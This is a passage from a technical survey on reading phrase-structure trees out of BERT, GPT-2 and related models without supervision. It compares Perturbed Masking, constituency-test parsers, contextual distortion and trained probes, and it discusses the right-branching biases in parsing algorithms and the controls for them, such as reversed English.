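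Once the published version has chosen "chased" as the first word of the right part, it also makes "chased" a unit on its own and groups everything after it, without using the matrix. This grouping is correct here, and often is in English. Wu and colleagues added this right-branching preference to match the parsers they were comparing against, and report that removing it lowers the score by only 0.9 points.

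With BERT-base, MART scores 42.1 on the PTB test set, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees in the same evaluation. Li and Lu, in a later comparison described below, list the layer used as 12, the last one. MART finds 47% of verb phrases, more than the attention readouts did but far fewer than right-branching trees.

When reviewers called the scores underwhelming, Wu and colleagues replied that their result is a lower bound on what BERT knows, and that BERT's own "natural" syntax need not match the linguists'. To show that this syntax is useful, they extracted dependency trees from BERT and gave them to a sentiment classifier. The classifier reached 76.0% accuracy on laptop reviews and 81.2% on restaurant reviews, compared with 76.1% and 81.0% using a standard parser's trees. But it reached 75.2% and 81.1% with only word positions and no tree, so the experiment is a weak test of tree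 quality.

### What is left after the controls

Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, replaced BERT's vectors in MART with random ones. The trees still scored 29.7, compared with 42.1 using BERT's vectors and 18.1 for random trees, so about 12 points of MART's score come from BERT. They also scored MART's trees against right-branching trees and got 56.1, which means that MART's trees are closer to right-branching trees than to the gold trees.

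A third substitution is more favourable to BERT. When Niu and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with syntactic distances, which fully encode a binary tree, MART scored only 50.1. Because MART missed about half of a tree that its input fully specified, it is a poor measure of how much of the tree BERT encodes, although the low score may also mean that MART works poorly with single numbers in place of vectors.

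Niu and colleagues then tested the premise that words in the same constituent affect each other more. If it holds, the impact between neighbouring words should fall as their syntactic distance rises, giving a strong negative correlation. The average correlation within PTB test sentences was weakly positive, between 0.20 and 0.26. "Media" and "transitions" are therefore not representative of neighbouring words in general. This result doesn't rule out a signal in the rest of the matrix, since MART averages over all pairs and most of them aren't neighbours.

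Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, challenges the idea of a natural syntax. The paper compares the dependency trees that Perturbed Masking extracts from English sentences with Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, and reports several major discrepancies that have no counterpart in linguistic theory. Wu and colleagues had described a harmless kind of disagreement. In "on Sunday", their method makes "on" the governor, as another established convention does, while the annotators chose "Sunday". If Buder-Gröndahl is right, many of the disagreements are not of this kind, and human grammar may be the wrong analogy for whatever the impacts reflect.

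The critique concerns dependency trees, so it doesn't lower the constituency score. But it weakens the most generous interpretation of that score, that the missing 58 points reflect BERT's own, equally valid phrases. I think the more modest interpretation still holds, that training puts some information about phrases into the impacts and MART recovers part of it.

### Constituency tests with a trained judge

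MART measures how single words affect each other. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (Cao, Kitaev and Klein, 2020) instead automates the tests linguists use on whole phrases. The method builds eight altered sentences for every span of a sentence. Three replace the span with "it", "ones" or "did so", two move it to the front or the end, two put it in a cleft ("it is…", "it was…"), and one repeats it with "and". A model then estimates the probability that each altered sentence is grammatical, and the span's score is the average of the eight probabilities. A chart parser picks the binary tree whose spans have the highest total score.

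To judge whether a sentence is acceptable, Cao and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, which they trained further on five million news sentences. They trained it to distinguish real sentences from corrupted copies, with words shuffled, swapped or dropped. The training used no annotated trees, but it changed all 125 million of the model's weights, so this is no longer a readout from a frozen model.

The resulting parser scores 48.2. Its grammaticality model is mediocre on a standard test, where its correlation with linguists' judgments is 0.21, against 0.73 for a RoBERTa trained on such judgments. But using that RoBERTa instead produced trees that scored about six points lower. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because a failed constituency test looks more like a scrambled sentence than like the subtle errors linguists discuss.

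Single tests are also weak, with an F1 between 11 and 21 when one test alone is used to classify each span. The coordination test accepts over 89% of the constituents of every phrase type, but also 46% of the spans that aren't constituents. Most of the parser's accuracy comes from averaging the tests and requiring the accepted spans to form a tree.

Cao and colleagues then parse a batch of sentences, treat the resulting trees as correct, and train the judge to accept every test on a span in the tree and reject every test on a span outside it. After one pass over about 7,400 unannotated sentences, the average F1 of four runs was 62.8, and the best run reached 65.9. In the best run, recall rose from 33% to 68% for verb phrases and from 23% to 66% for subordinate clauses, which are the phrases that the attention readouts miss.

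After this refinement, the model no longer measures grammaticality in the ordinary sense. It accepts "did so" as a replacement for 73% of prepositional phrases, up from 17%, although "the dog slept did so" is not English. It has become a constituent classifier with oddly formatted input. The 62.8 therefore shows what RoBERTa can learn from its own initial predictions. Only the 48.2 bears on what RoBERTa had learned beforehand, and even that score came after extra training on five million sentences.

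### The same tests on a frozen model

Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, dropped the judge. They alter the sentence around each span and measure how far the frozen model's hidden states move, on the hypothesis that they move less when the span is a constituent. In "she fed the old dog yesterday", the alterations for a good and a bad span are:

| Alteration | "the old dog" | "fed the" | Hidden states compared |
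|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | she fed (mask) yesterday | she (mask) old dog yesterday | Words outside the span |
| Decontextualisation | (mask) the old dog (mask) | (mask) fed the (mask) | Words inside the span |
| Movement to the front | the old dog, she fed, yesterday | fed the, she, old dog yesterday | All words |
| Movement to the end | she fed, yesterday, the old dog | she, old dog yesterday, fed the | All words |

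The distortion is the sum of squared differences between the old and new hidden states, divided by the number of words. A span in the middle of the sentence gets eight distortion scores because Li and Lu score the three pieces of the sentence separately for each movement. They average the eight scores into *d*.

Long spans have lower distortion than short ones whether or not they are constituents, so *d* can't be compared across lengths. Li and Lu divide each span's score by the combined size of the scores of all spans of that length in the sentence:

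$$\hat d(i,j) = \frac{d(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j'-i'=j-i} d(i',j')^2}}$$

A chart parser then finds the tree with the lowest total. The only setting to choose is the layer. For BERT-base, choosing one of 12 layers on the annotated development set takes under four bits of information, compared with about 80 for choosing 20 heads. Shi and colleagues' objection to tuning on annotated trees is therefore weak here.

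BERT-base scores 49.0 at layer 10, BERT-large 48.2, RoBERTa-base 46.7 and RoBERTa-large 48.8. The frozen RoBERTa-base is only 1.5 points behind Cao and colleagues' parser before refinement. BERT-base finds 74% of prepositional phrases and 65% of noun phrases, but only 39% of verb phrases.

Li and Lu present this as the best result without training, and it does beat every readout in their comparison. They leave out Zeng and Xiong's parser, which reads attention weights directly:

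| Readout from BERT-base | Chosen with annotated trees | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distances, Kim and colleagues | One of 348 settings | 32.4 |
| Perturbed Masking with MART, Wu and colleagues | One layer | 42.1 |
| Merged trees, Kim, Li and Lee | 20 heads | 42.7 |
| Contextual distortion, Li and Lu | One layer | 49.0 |
| Attention across the split, Zeng and Xiong | A few heads | 50.9 |

So altering the input does not recover more phrase structure than attention can. Its advantage is that it needs almost no selection, whereas Zeng and Xiong's score depends heavily on which heads they choose.

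Li and Lu's method averages 45.8 across eight other languages with multilingual BERT, against 42.7 for Kim, Li and Lee's method. It scores higher in six of the languages and lower in Hungarian and Korean, where the gap is six points.

### Feature, parser or linguistic tests

The parser alone can't explain Li and Lu's score of 49.0. If the hidden states moved equally for all spans of the same length, the normalised scores in a 20-word sentence would add up to 6.4 for a right-branching tree and 4.4 for a balanced one, because each length's total is split among fewer spans when the spans are long. The parser would therefore avoid right-branching trees, whereas MART's shortcut favours them. Balanced trees score 18.5 on the PTB, so most of the 49.0 must come from the distortions. The bias against long spans may also be one reason the method misses verb phrases.

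With BERT-base and the same parser, movement alone scores 40.6, decontextualisation 37.6 and substitution 25.4. None of them beats MART alone, and the gain comes from adding their scores. Taking the lowest of the three scores for each span, which treats passing one test as enough, gives only 41.6. By contrast, *Focused Contrastive Training for Test-based Constituency Analysis* (2021) reports that, for a trained judge of pronoun-like replacements, taking the maximum over tests beat averaging. The two findings are compatible because "it" replaces noun phrases and "did so" replaces verb phrases, so no phrase should pass both tests.

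Substitution is the weakest of the three, although it is the closest to BERT's training task. Movement is the strongest in three of the four models and produces the strangest sentences. In German, though, leaving movement out raised the development score from 43.9 to 45.7. Li and Lu attribute this to German's strict word order, which is puzzling because German orders its phrases more freely than English does.

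Li and Lu don't report a score for an untrained BERT, or for alterations with no linguistic motivation. The nearest control is an earlier experiment that used no parser. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) swapped two spans of a PTB sentence and measured how far BERT's hidden states moved. Swapping two phrases moved them less than swapping two non-phrases of the same lengths, even for the words that stayed in place. Swapping two neighbouring words had a larger effect when a phrase boundary lay between them, and the effect grew with the number of boundaries. Untrained models showed no such trend across their layers.

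This shows, without using a parser, that hidden states respond to phrase boundaries because of training. It is unclear how much of the increase from 42.1 to 49.0 comes from scoring whole spans and how much comes from the particular tests, because nobody has run the chart parser on Wu and colleagues' impact scores.

### Models that read left to right

None of these experiments includes GPT-2. Li and Lu list the restriction to masked models as a limitation of their method, and a 2025 survey, *Towards Transparent AI*, discusses Perturbed Masking as a technique for encoder-only models such as BERT.

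GPT-2 has no mask symbol, but one could instead block attention to word *j* and see how the prediction of word *i* changes. The larger problem is that the impact matrix would be triangular, like GPT-2's attention matrices. In the invented matrix above, the missing half contains the four strongest impacts, those of "dog" on "the" and "old" and of "cat" on "a" and "chased".

Li and Lu's tests would fail on GPT-2 in a more specific way. Substitution measures the change in the words around a span. If the span ends the sentence, the only words around it come before it, and in GPT-2 those don't change, so the distortion is zero. A right-branching tree consists entirely of such spans, so with substitution alone the parser would return that tree for every sentence and score 39.4 without any knowledge of English. Decontextualisation has the opposite bias. A span at the start of the sentence has no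 left context to lose, so the left-branching tree has zero distortion. Movement still produces real changes, but an average of all three tests would carry both biases.

Cao and colleagues' approach would transfer to GPT-2 most easily, because it needs only a judgment of whether a whole sentence is grammatical, and GPT-2 assigns every sentence a probability. However, Niu and colleagues warn that length, word frequency and meaning also affect these probabilities, and most constituency tests change a sentence's length.

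A newer method, *Perturbation* (2026), alters a model's representations instead of the words, so it works on both masked and left-to-right models. It pushes the model towards an ungrammatical completion, such as "I know who the man liked him", and checks whether sentences with the same construction are affected similarly. So far it has addressed word senses and constructions like this one, in which a question word stands in for a missing object, and it does not produce trees.

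## How much of the score is a built-in preference for right-branching trees

Right-branching trees score 39.4 on the PTB without a language model. A readout that favors such trees therefore gains points on English that don't come from BERT or GPT-2, and it loses points on left-branching languages. This preference can come from the parsing algorithm, the pattern of the algorithm's input numbers, or what the model learned. Some researchers have also added it on purpose.

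### A parser that splits at words

The parser that Shen and colleagues introduced with syntactic distances in 2017 cut the sentence at the largest distance, then separated the word just after the cut, $x_i$, from the words that followed it. This gave the structure $((x_{<i})\,(x_i\,(x_{>i})))$. The parser then repeated the procedure on the words before $x_i$ and on the words after it, so each distance in effect served as a score for a word. Several later systems reused this parser, including the language model in *Ordered Neurons* (2018).

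Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, worked out which trees the algorithm can return. Their example of one it cannot return is

((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))

The parser first splits "some trees grow branches leftwards" between "trees" and "grow" only if "grow" has the highest score in the sentence. "Grow" then also has the highest score within "grow branches leftwards", so the parser has to separate it from the other two words. It can return ((some trees) (grow (branches leftwards))), but after that first split no set of scores will make it group "grow branches".

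Dyer and colleagues prove that the unreachable trees are exactly those whose bracketing contains ")((" when single words have no brackets of their own. This sequence occurs where a phrase of several words ends and two phrases begin at the next word, which is common in ordinary English. In "the old dog chased a cat and slept", both "chased a cat" and "chased a cat and slept" begin right after "the old dog", so the parser has to miss at least one of the three phrases.

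The number of reachable trees for *n* words, starting from $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, is

$$a_n = 2a_{n-1} + \sum_{k=3}^{n-1} a_{k-1}\,a_{n-k}$$

The first term counts the trees that split off the first or the last word. The sum counts those in which word *k* has the highest score, with *k* − 1 words before it and *n* − *k* after it. The sum starts at *k* = 3 because the parser also splits off the first word when the second word has the highest score, and the first term already counts those trees. For one to six words, the parser can produce 1, 1, 2, 5, 13 and 35 trees, out of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 possible binary trees. It can produce fewer than half of the trees for ten words and about one in ten for 20 words.

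The parser's bias toward right-branching trees affects its F1 score on English more than the trees it cannot produce. Suppose the scores are random. In "the old dog chased a cat", the parser returns "chased a cat" if either "dog" or "chased" has the highest score among the last four words, which happens half the time. It returns "the old dog" only if "chased" has the highest score among the first four words, which happens a quarter of the time. A phrase at the end of a sentence is twice as likely to appear as a phrase of the same length at the start. With gap splitting, both phrases would appear a third of the time.

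Dyer and colleagues used simulation to estimate how much the parser's preference for right-branching trees raises F1 on the PTB test set. With random scores, the parser has an expected F1 of 19.9, compared with 18.3 when all binary trees are equally likely. Its mirror image, which puts the highest-scoring word at the end of the left part, gets 16.8. Zhang (2020), in *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, got 20.3 with a similar baseline that splits in random order.

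A right-branching preference worth 1.6 points can make a much larger difference when the scores carry information. Dyer and colleagues took an ordinary LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and erases part of its memory at each step, and scored each word by how much the network erased. The trees built from these scores reached an F1 of 47.0, about the same as the 47.7 of *Ordered Neurons*, whose network has a special mechanism for tracking phrases. With the mirror-image parser, the same LSTM scored 33.8. Li, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods*, likewise report that the 2017 model loses more than ten points when they flip its parser to favor left-branching trees.

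These drops in score overstate the bias. If an LSTM erases a lot of its memory on reading "chased", a phrase probably ended just before that word. The mirror-image parser splits after "chased", so it misplaces the boundary as well as favoring left-branching trees. Neither comparison separates the effect of the misplaced boundary from the effect of the branching preference.

Splitting at the gaps between words removes the flaw. When a parser splits at the highest-scoring word, that word stays in one of the two new parts, where it again has the highest score and determines the next split. A gap ends up in neither part, so the next split depends only on scores the parser has not yet used. The parser can then produce any binary tree, and random scores favour neither left- nor right-branching trees. Scoring whole spans has the same advantage. Dyer and colleagues recommended both remedies, but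 wrote that conventional sequential networks offered no obvious gap or span scores. The difference between neighbouring words' attention distributions is a suitable gap score, and Kim and colleagues chose gap splitting because of Dyer and colleagues' analysis.

### Running English backwards

The analysis by Dyer and colleagues applies to one algorithm. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, devised a test for any readout. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who ranked attention heads.) They reverse every sentence, so that "the old dog chased a cat" becomes "cat a chased dog old the", and reverse its gold tree to match. The result is a left-branching language with the vocabulary, phrase lengths and subject matter of English. A comparison of English with Japanese would also change all of those. They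 call the difference between the two scores the branching gap:

$$B = F_1(\text{English}) - F_1(\text{reversed English})$$

A readout with no built-in preference for right-branching trees should score about the same on English and reversed English. For comparison, plain right-branching trees score 35.8 on English and 10.4 on reversed English, a gap of 25.4 points.

A BERT trained on English would see reversed text as nonsense, so the test needs a new model for each direction. Li, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, GPT-2 and an LSTM from scratch on a million lines of Wikipedia plus the PTB training sentences, and again on the same text reversed. They then applied three published readouts to BERT and GPT-2, choosing heads and layers on the development set:

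| Readout | Model | English | Reversed English | Branching gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within spans, Mareček and Rosa (2018) | BERT | 27.8 | 29.6 | −1.8 |
| | GPT-2 | 27.9 | 23.5 | +4.4 |
| Neighbour distances with gap splitting, Kim and colleagues | BERT | 24.9 | 25.2 | −0.3 |
| | GPT-2 | 31.1 | 36.3 | −5.2 |
| MART, Wu and colleagues | BERT | 35.8 | 19.5 | +16.3 |
| | GPT-2 | 32.4 | 22.0 | +10.4 |

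These scores are lower than the published ones because they are corpus-level F1 scores and because the models were trained on far less text than the released models. Training a reversed BERT at full size was too expensive. The gaps are therefore better evidence about the readouts than about Google's BERT or OpenAI's GPT-2.

MART with BERT has by far the largest gap, almost two thirds of the gap for pure right-branching trees. Its English score of 35.82 also matches the right-branching baseline to two decimals. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if the setting chosen on the development set produced right-branching trees for nearly every English sentence.

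### Algorithm, features and model

To find the source of a difference in parsing scores, Li, Liu and colleagues replaced parts of the readout with random numbers. They tested the parsing algorithm for branching bias by feeding it random scores. They tested the choice of feature by turning random hidden states or attention weights into distances and parsing them with gap splitting. They then parsed the trained models' hidden states with gap splitting, a combination that had shown no branching bias in either test.

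| What the test isolates | Setting | English | Reversed English | Branching gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm (random scores) | Gap splitting | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 |
| | Mareček and Rosa's splitting | 21.37 | 21.45 | −0.08 |
| | MART | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
| Feature (random weights) | Hidden states | 18.39 | 18.29 | about 0 |
| | Full attention, as in BERT | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 |
| | Attention to earlier words only, as in GPT-2 | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 |
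| Trained model (hidden states) | BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| | GPT-2 | 23.85 | 26.09 | −2.24 |
| | LSTM | 28.72 | 26.22 | +2.50 |

Gap splitting passes this test. The word-splitting parser of 2017 has a score difference of +3.22 points on it, close to the 3.1 points between the two mirror-image parsers in the simulation by Dyer and colleagues. The two figures should agree, because running a right-leaning parser on reversed English is equivalent to running its mirror image on English.

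MART also sets the first word of the right-hand part apart from the rest, yet its gap is more than three times as large, probably because MART compares averages over blocks of its matrix. Averages over very small blocks of random numbers vary the most, so many of the best-looking splits fall near the ends of the sentence. Because of the first-word rule, a split after the first word takes two words off the front, while a split before the last word takes only one off the back.

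With random scores, MART beats random trees by about eight points on English and trails them by about three on reversed English, so its gap between the two texts combines a gain and a loss. The gain is smaller when the scores are informative. When Wu and colleagues removed the right-branching preference, their score with Google's BERT fell by only 0.9 points. The preference therefore contributes little directly to MART's published score, even though the algorithm is strongly biased.

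The sign of the gap depends on the language. In the German treebank, right-branching trees score lower than left-branching ones, so the same rightward bias that gives MART +10.4 in Chinese gives it −8.1 in German. A gap near zero rules out a bias to the left or right, but not other biases. Mareček and Rosa's algorithm scores 21.4 on random numbers, three points above random trees, in both directions. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that it favours balanced trees. That would explain the score only if balanced trees beat random ones, and the published figures disagree. *Ordered Neurons* lists 24.5 for balanced trees and 18.4 for random ones, whereas Kim and colleagues report 18.5 and 18.1.

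Attention restricted to earlier words, as in GPT-2, favours right-branching trees even before training, because of the shrinking distances worked out earlier for a GPT-2 head that spreads its weight evenly. The random weights show this preference only weakly, scoring 20.4 on English against 18.3 for random trees, because they make the rows uneven. A freshly initialised GPT-2 has more even rows, so its preference would probably be stronger. The triangular shape raises the score of an uninformative head on English but lowers it to 13.2 on reversed English.

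The hidden states of the trained BERT show no preference for left- or right-branching trees. Those of GPT-2 and the LSTM show small preferences in opposite directions, although both models read from left to right. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest the architectures may differ in their branching preference, but add that GPT-2 models trained on English with different random seeds can differ by around 1.5 points. Each gap is a difference between two separately trained models, so a gap of two points could easily be noise.

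### Why a trained GPT-2 leans the other way

With neighbour distances and gap splitting, the trained GPT-2 unexpectedly scores higher on reversed English (36.3) than on English (31.1). This difference of −5.2 points suggests a preference for left-branching trees, whereas random attention of the same shape leans to the right by 7.3 points. The readout selected on the development set must have used attention here, since the hidden states score much lower. Li, Liu and colleagues report the left lean without explaining it, and the hidden states account for at most two points of it.

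Noun phrases may explain the gap. As noted earlier, a GPT-2 head cannot make every word of "the old dog" attend to "dog". In reversed English the phrase is "dog old the", and all three words can attend to "dog". This readout recovers short noun phrases best, so it should work better on a model that reads English backwards. If this explanation is right, the gap reflects how English noun phrases interact with left-to-right reading, and the readout may have no general preference for left-branching trees. Scoring noun phrases separately in the two directions would test this, but nobody has published that comparison.

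Newer work on word order bears on the question only indirectly. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, trained small GPT-2-style models on 192 artificial languages that share one grammar and differ only in word order. The models predicted left-branching languages better. The largest effect came from relative clauses, which the models handled better before the noun than after it. But on natural languages, models trained on 5 MB of text showed no preference, and models trained on 1 GB did best on right-branching languages with English-like order. Arzt and colleagues attribute this to the better data available for such languages.

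Reversed English has the same data quality as English, so the artificial languages are the closer comparison, and the results on them agree with the trained GPT-2's lean toward left-branching trees. But Arzt and colleagues measured how well the models predict words, not the trees read from their attention. They also warn that the preference may come partly from the artificial grammar, which has no semantic constraints on which words go together.

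Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *Tree-shape Uncertainty for Analyzing the Inherent Branching Bias of Unsupervised Parsing Models*, object to measuring bias against gold trees because different grammars with different trees can generate the same text. A parser trained on English may produce right-branching trees because of a built-in bias or because it learned them from the data, and a comparison with gold trees may not distinguish the two. Ishii and Miyao instead train parsers on texts that favour neither left- nor right-branching trees.

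According to Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, two parsers that learn from raw text favour right-branching trees: the 2017 model of Shen and colleagues and URNNG, an unsupervised grammar-based network. A third, DIORA, which scores spans with a chart, has almost no such preference. The preference can also depend on sentence length and vocabulary size. The objection applies to the rows for trained models in the table above, but not to the rows for random numbers, which involve no learning.

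### Adding the preference on purpose

Kim and colleagues built a right-branching preference into a second version of their readout, where they could switch it on and off. They wanted to see what earlier parsers had gained from their hidden lean, and whether the language models already had the preference themselves. If adding it changed nothing, they reasoned, the models must already capture it. With $m = n - 1$ gaps in the sentence, the new distances are

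$$\hat d_i = d_i + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}(d) \cdot \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{m-1}\Big)$$

Kim and colleagues set λ to 1.5 by experiment. This adds 1.5 times the average distance to the first gap and nothing to the last, and the bonus falls in equal steps between them.

The sentence "the old dog chased a cat that had stolen its dinner" has ten gaps between words. If the average distance is 0.20, and the readout assigns 0.35 to the gap between "dog" and "chased" and 0.40 to the gap between "cat" and "that", then without the bonus it splits before "that" and breaks up the verb phrase. The bonus raises the gap before "chased" by 0.23 to 0.58 and the gap before "that" by 0.13 to 0.53, so the readout splits off the subject first and keeps the verb phrase whole, provided no other gap is larger.

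Neighbouring gaps get almost the same bonus, so the order of splits inside a short phrase rarely changes. The term mostly affects comparisons between distant gaps, which decide the large constituents. The results on the PTB test set follow this pattern (sentence-level F1, then the percentage of gold phrases recovered, each without and with the added term):

| Trees | F1 | Subordinate clauses | Verb phrases | Noun phrases |
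|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.4 → 42.3 | 28 → 45 | 28 → 49 | 42 → 46 |
| BERT-large | 34.2 → 44.4 | 34 → 55 | 27 → 48 | 43 → 48 |
| GPT-2 | 37.1 → 41.3 | 32 → 43 | 27 → 38 | 47 → 49 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 → 42.3 | 41 → 54 | 21 → 39 | 51 → 50 |
| Right-branching | 39.4 | 68 | 71 | 24 |

The ten-point gain for BERT-base comes from a fact about English word order that Kim and colleagues added to the method. If a head's distances were all equal, and so carried no information, the added term alone would produce right-branching trees and score 39.4. In the second version, the four models beat this baseline by only 1.9 to 5.0 points, but their trees contain about twice as many of the noun phrases as the baseline's.

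On MNLI, the collection of shorter sentences, adding the right-branching term makes BERT-base's trees nearly the same as right-branching trees. The term raises their F1 from 36.1 to 52.7, while right-branching trees score 51.9. The results by phrase type are also close. BERT-base's trees recover 64% of subordinate clauses, 70% of verb phrases and 30% of adverb phrases, against 65%, 75% and 30% for right-branching trees. The head, chosen on the development set, was in layer 2, and the term evidently determined most of the tree structure.

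Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not properly capture the right-branching nature of English, at least as measured by their method. But they would get the same result if the models represented long phrases in a form that neighbour distances cannot detect. Their experiment with a trained probe on XLNet supports this second explanation. The zero-shot readout recovers 26% of verb phrases without the added term and 50% with it. The linear probe recovers 67% on XLNet's best layer, but only 29% on an untrained XLNet. Training on gold trees can teach a probe that English branches to the right, but the probe on the untrained network had the same training and still recovered few verb phrases. So the hidden states of the trained XLNet contain information about verb phrases that neighbour distances do not capture. Kim and colleagues did not run this probe on BERT or GPT-2.

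GPT-2 gains less from the term than BERT does. The scores by phrase type suggest that this isn't because GPT-2 already has more of the preference, though that might follow from Kim and colleagues' reasoning. Without the term, GPT-2 recovers 27% of verb phrases and BERT-base 28%. GPT-2's higher starting score comes largely from prepositional phrases, of which it recovers 55% against BERT's 31%. GPT-2 medium loses some of these when the term is added, falling from 67% to 56%, although a different head was also selected for it on the development set.

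Zhang offers a reason why left-to-right models in particular might miss clauses. When such a model reads "before" or "after", it cannot yet tell whether a clause follows or only a phrase such as "after 2 hours", whereas a verb reliably marks the start of a verb phrase. Zhang retrained the *Ordered Neurons* model five times and found that it tends to place its highest split right before a verb. In "before prices stabilize", it separates "stabilize" from "before prices", which breaks up the clause. Across 30 sampled clauses, the five models did this in 67% to 90% of cases. To fix this, Zhang proposed training on masked words, as BERT does, but without the added term BERT-base recovers fewer subordinate clauses than GPT-2.

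### Controls for a lean in either direction

Running the parsing algorithm on random scores is the control that takes the least compute, because it needs no language model. It would have revealed MART's preference for right-branching trees and the tendency of Mareček and Rosa's splitting to produce balanced ones. An untrained model of the same architecture should then go through the whole readout, including the search for the best head. Kim and colleagues' untrained XLNet is not a suitable control for GPT-2 because the architectures differ. Li, Liu and colleagues came closer with random triangular weights, but they averaged the scores over ten random seeds and did not pick the best head.

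Testing a parser on a left-branching language can reveal a right-branching bias that English scores hide. Li, Cao and colleagues trained several unsupervised parsers on English and on Japanese. On English, URNNG scored 39.58, exactly the score of right-branching trees, with no variation over five runs. That could have passed for moderate success, but on Japanese it scored 6.9, against 6.4 for right-branching trees and 20.6 for left-branching ones. They say it had collapsed into the right-branching rule, probably because training was slow and they could tune it only lightly. They recommend testing on both left-branching and right-branching languages and reporting the average and spread over several training runs. For BERT and GPT-2, this would require a multilingual model or a pair of models trained on normal and reversed text.

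The baseline also needs the same preprocessing as the trees. In the same study, the right-branching score fell from 39.6 to 0.5 when the test sentences kept their punctuation without any correction for it, and almost any readout would look impressive against a baseline that low.

Another check is to measure the shape of the extracted trees. *Re-evaluating the Need for Multimodal Signals in Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2022) uses the mean branching factor, which divides the number of words on the right of each split by the number on the left and averages these ratios over the tree. For six words, the right-branching tree gets 3, the left-branching tree 0.46 and ((the (old dog)) (chased (a cat))) 1.4. The paper treats any value above 1 as right-branching, but that threshold is too low for an average. A parser that divides three words as 1 + 2 and as 2 + 1 equally often has no preference,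 yet its ratios for that split are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so random trees make a better reference point than 1. A simpler measure is the F1 between the extracted trees and right-branching trees, which Niu and colleagues computed for MART.

All-left and all-right trees can also serve as controls when researchers test whether feeding trees back into a model helps. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses them this way with GPT-2-style models that learn to generate sentences together with their brackets. Models trained on these trees predicted words worse and did much worse on tests of grammar than models trained on real parses, so the benefit of real parses did not come only from the extra computation that longer sequences allow.

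## Probes trained on hidden states

The linear layer that Kim and colleagues trained on XLNet found far more verb phrases than their untrained readouts did. Researchers usually keep such probes simple. A linear probe multiplies a word's vector by one matrix of learned weights and picks the label with the highest score, so it can compute weighted sums of the vector's 768 numbers but nothing that takes several steps.

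A probe can be accurate because the hidden states clearly mark the property, or because the probe has learned to infer it from something else in them, such as word identity. For example, "the" nearly always begins a noun phrase, and a probe could learn this from any vectors that distinguish words. An accuracy of 90% therefore means little without the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network, or on a task it can solve only by memorising.

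### The phrases above a word

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes on 17 tasks. For three of them, the probe predicts the label of a word's parent (the smallest phrase that contains it in the PTB tree), grandparent (the next phrase up) or great-grandparent (the one above that). For "cat" in "the old dog chased a cat", the labels are noun phrase, verb phrase and sentence.

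One experiment used the great-grandparent task to test whether a weak score comes from the vectors or from the probe. The vectors came from ELMo, a pair of LSTM language models that process the sentence in opposite directions.

| Probe on ELMo's vectors | Score on great-grandparents |
|---|---|
| Linear | 67.5 |
| One hidden layer, one word at a time | 78.8 |
| Small left-to-right LSTM, then linear | 85.0 |
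| Two-layer LSTM in both directions, then a hidden layer | 90.4 |

The small LSTM scores six points higher than the hidden-layer probe. It has slightly fewer weights, but it also reads the vectors of earlier words. Liu and colleagues conclude that ELMo's vectors do not capture the necessary information. A safer, narrower conclusion is that a word's own vector lacks some of that information, and the LSTM recovered part of it from the vectors of earlier words.

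Chunking is an easier task, in which the probe marks where short, non-overlapping phrases begin and continue. A linear probe scored 92.6 on BERT-base and 93.6 on BERT-large, compared with 62.3 on GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. OpenAI's first GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, scored 86.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between GPT and BERT to GPT processing text only from left to right. This is plausible, but GPT was also trained on about a quarter as much text.

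### Naming a phrase whose edges are given

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, gave a probe the start and end of a constituent and trained it to predict only the constituent's type. For "is a global brand" in a longer sentence, the correct type is verb phrase. The probe combines the vectors inside the span into one, using learned weights, and passes the result through a small network with a hidden layer. It receives no vectors from outside the span, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come from what the language model has already encoded in the vectors inside it.

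The task leaves out the hard part of parsing, which is finding the phrase. A probe can also partly solve it from the words alone, because a span that starts with "is" is probably a verb phrase. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors and counted only the gain over that baseline as the contribution of context.

In "What do you learn from context?" (2019), Tenney and colleagues compared two ways of reading BERT and the first GPT. One used the top layer together with the word vectors, and the other used an average of all the layers, with weights learned by the probe. The average did one to three points better over the study's eight tasks, which range from parts of speech to coreference. They attribute this to the middle layers holding the most relevant information. With averaged layers, BERT-base beat GPT by about two points over the same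 tasks. "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" (2019), by Tenney and two co-authors, traced where in BERT each kind of task becomes solvable. It found roughly the order of a traditional language-processing system, with parts of speech and syntax before meaning and reference.

### A whole tree from one label per word

Neither design produces a tree to grade against the treebank. *Parsing as Pretraining* (Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues, 2020) solves this by rewriting the tree as a sequence of labels, one per word. Each label has three parts. The first is the number of tree levels the word shares with the next word, written as the change from the previous word's number. The second is the category of the lowest phrase containing both words. The third records any phrase consisting of that word alone, and is always empty in the example below.

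| Word | Levels shared with the next word | Change | Lowest shared phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | +2 | noun phrase |
| old | 2 | 0 | noun phrase |
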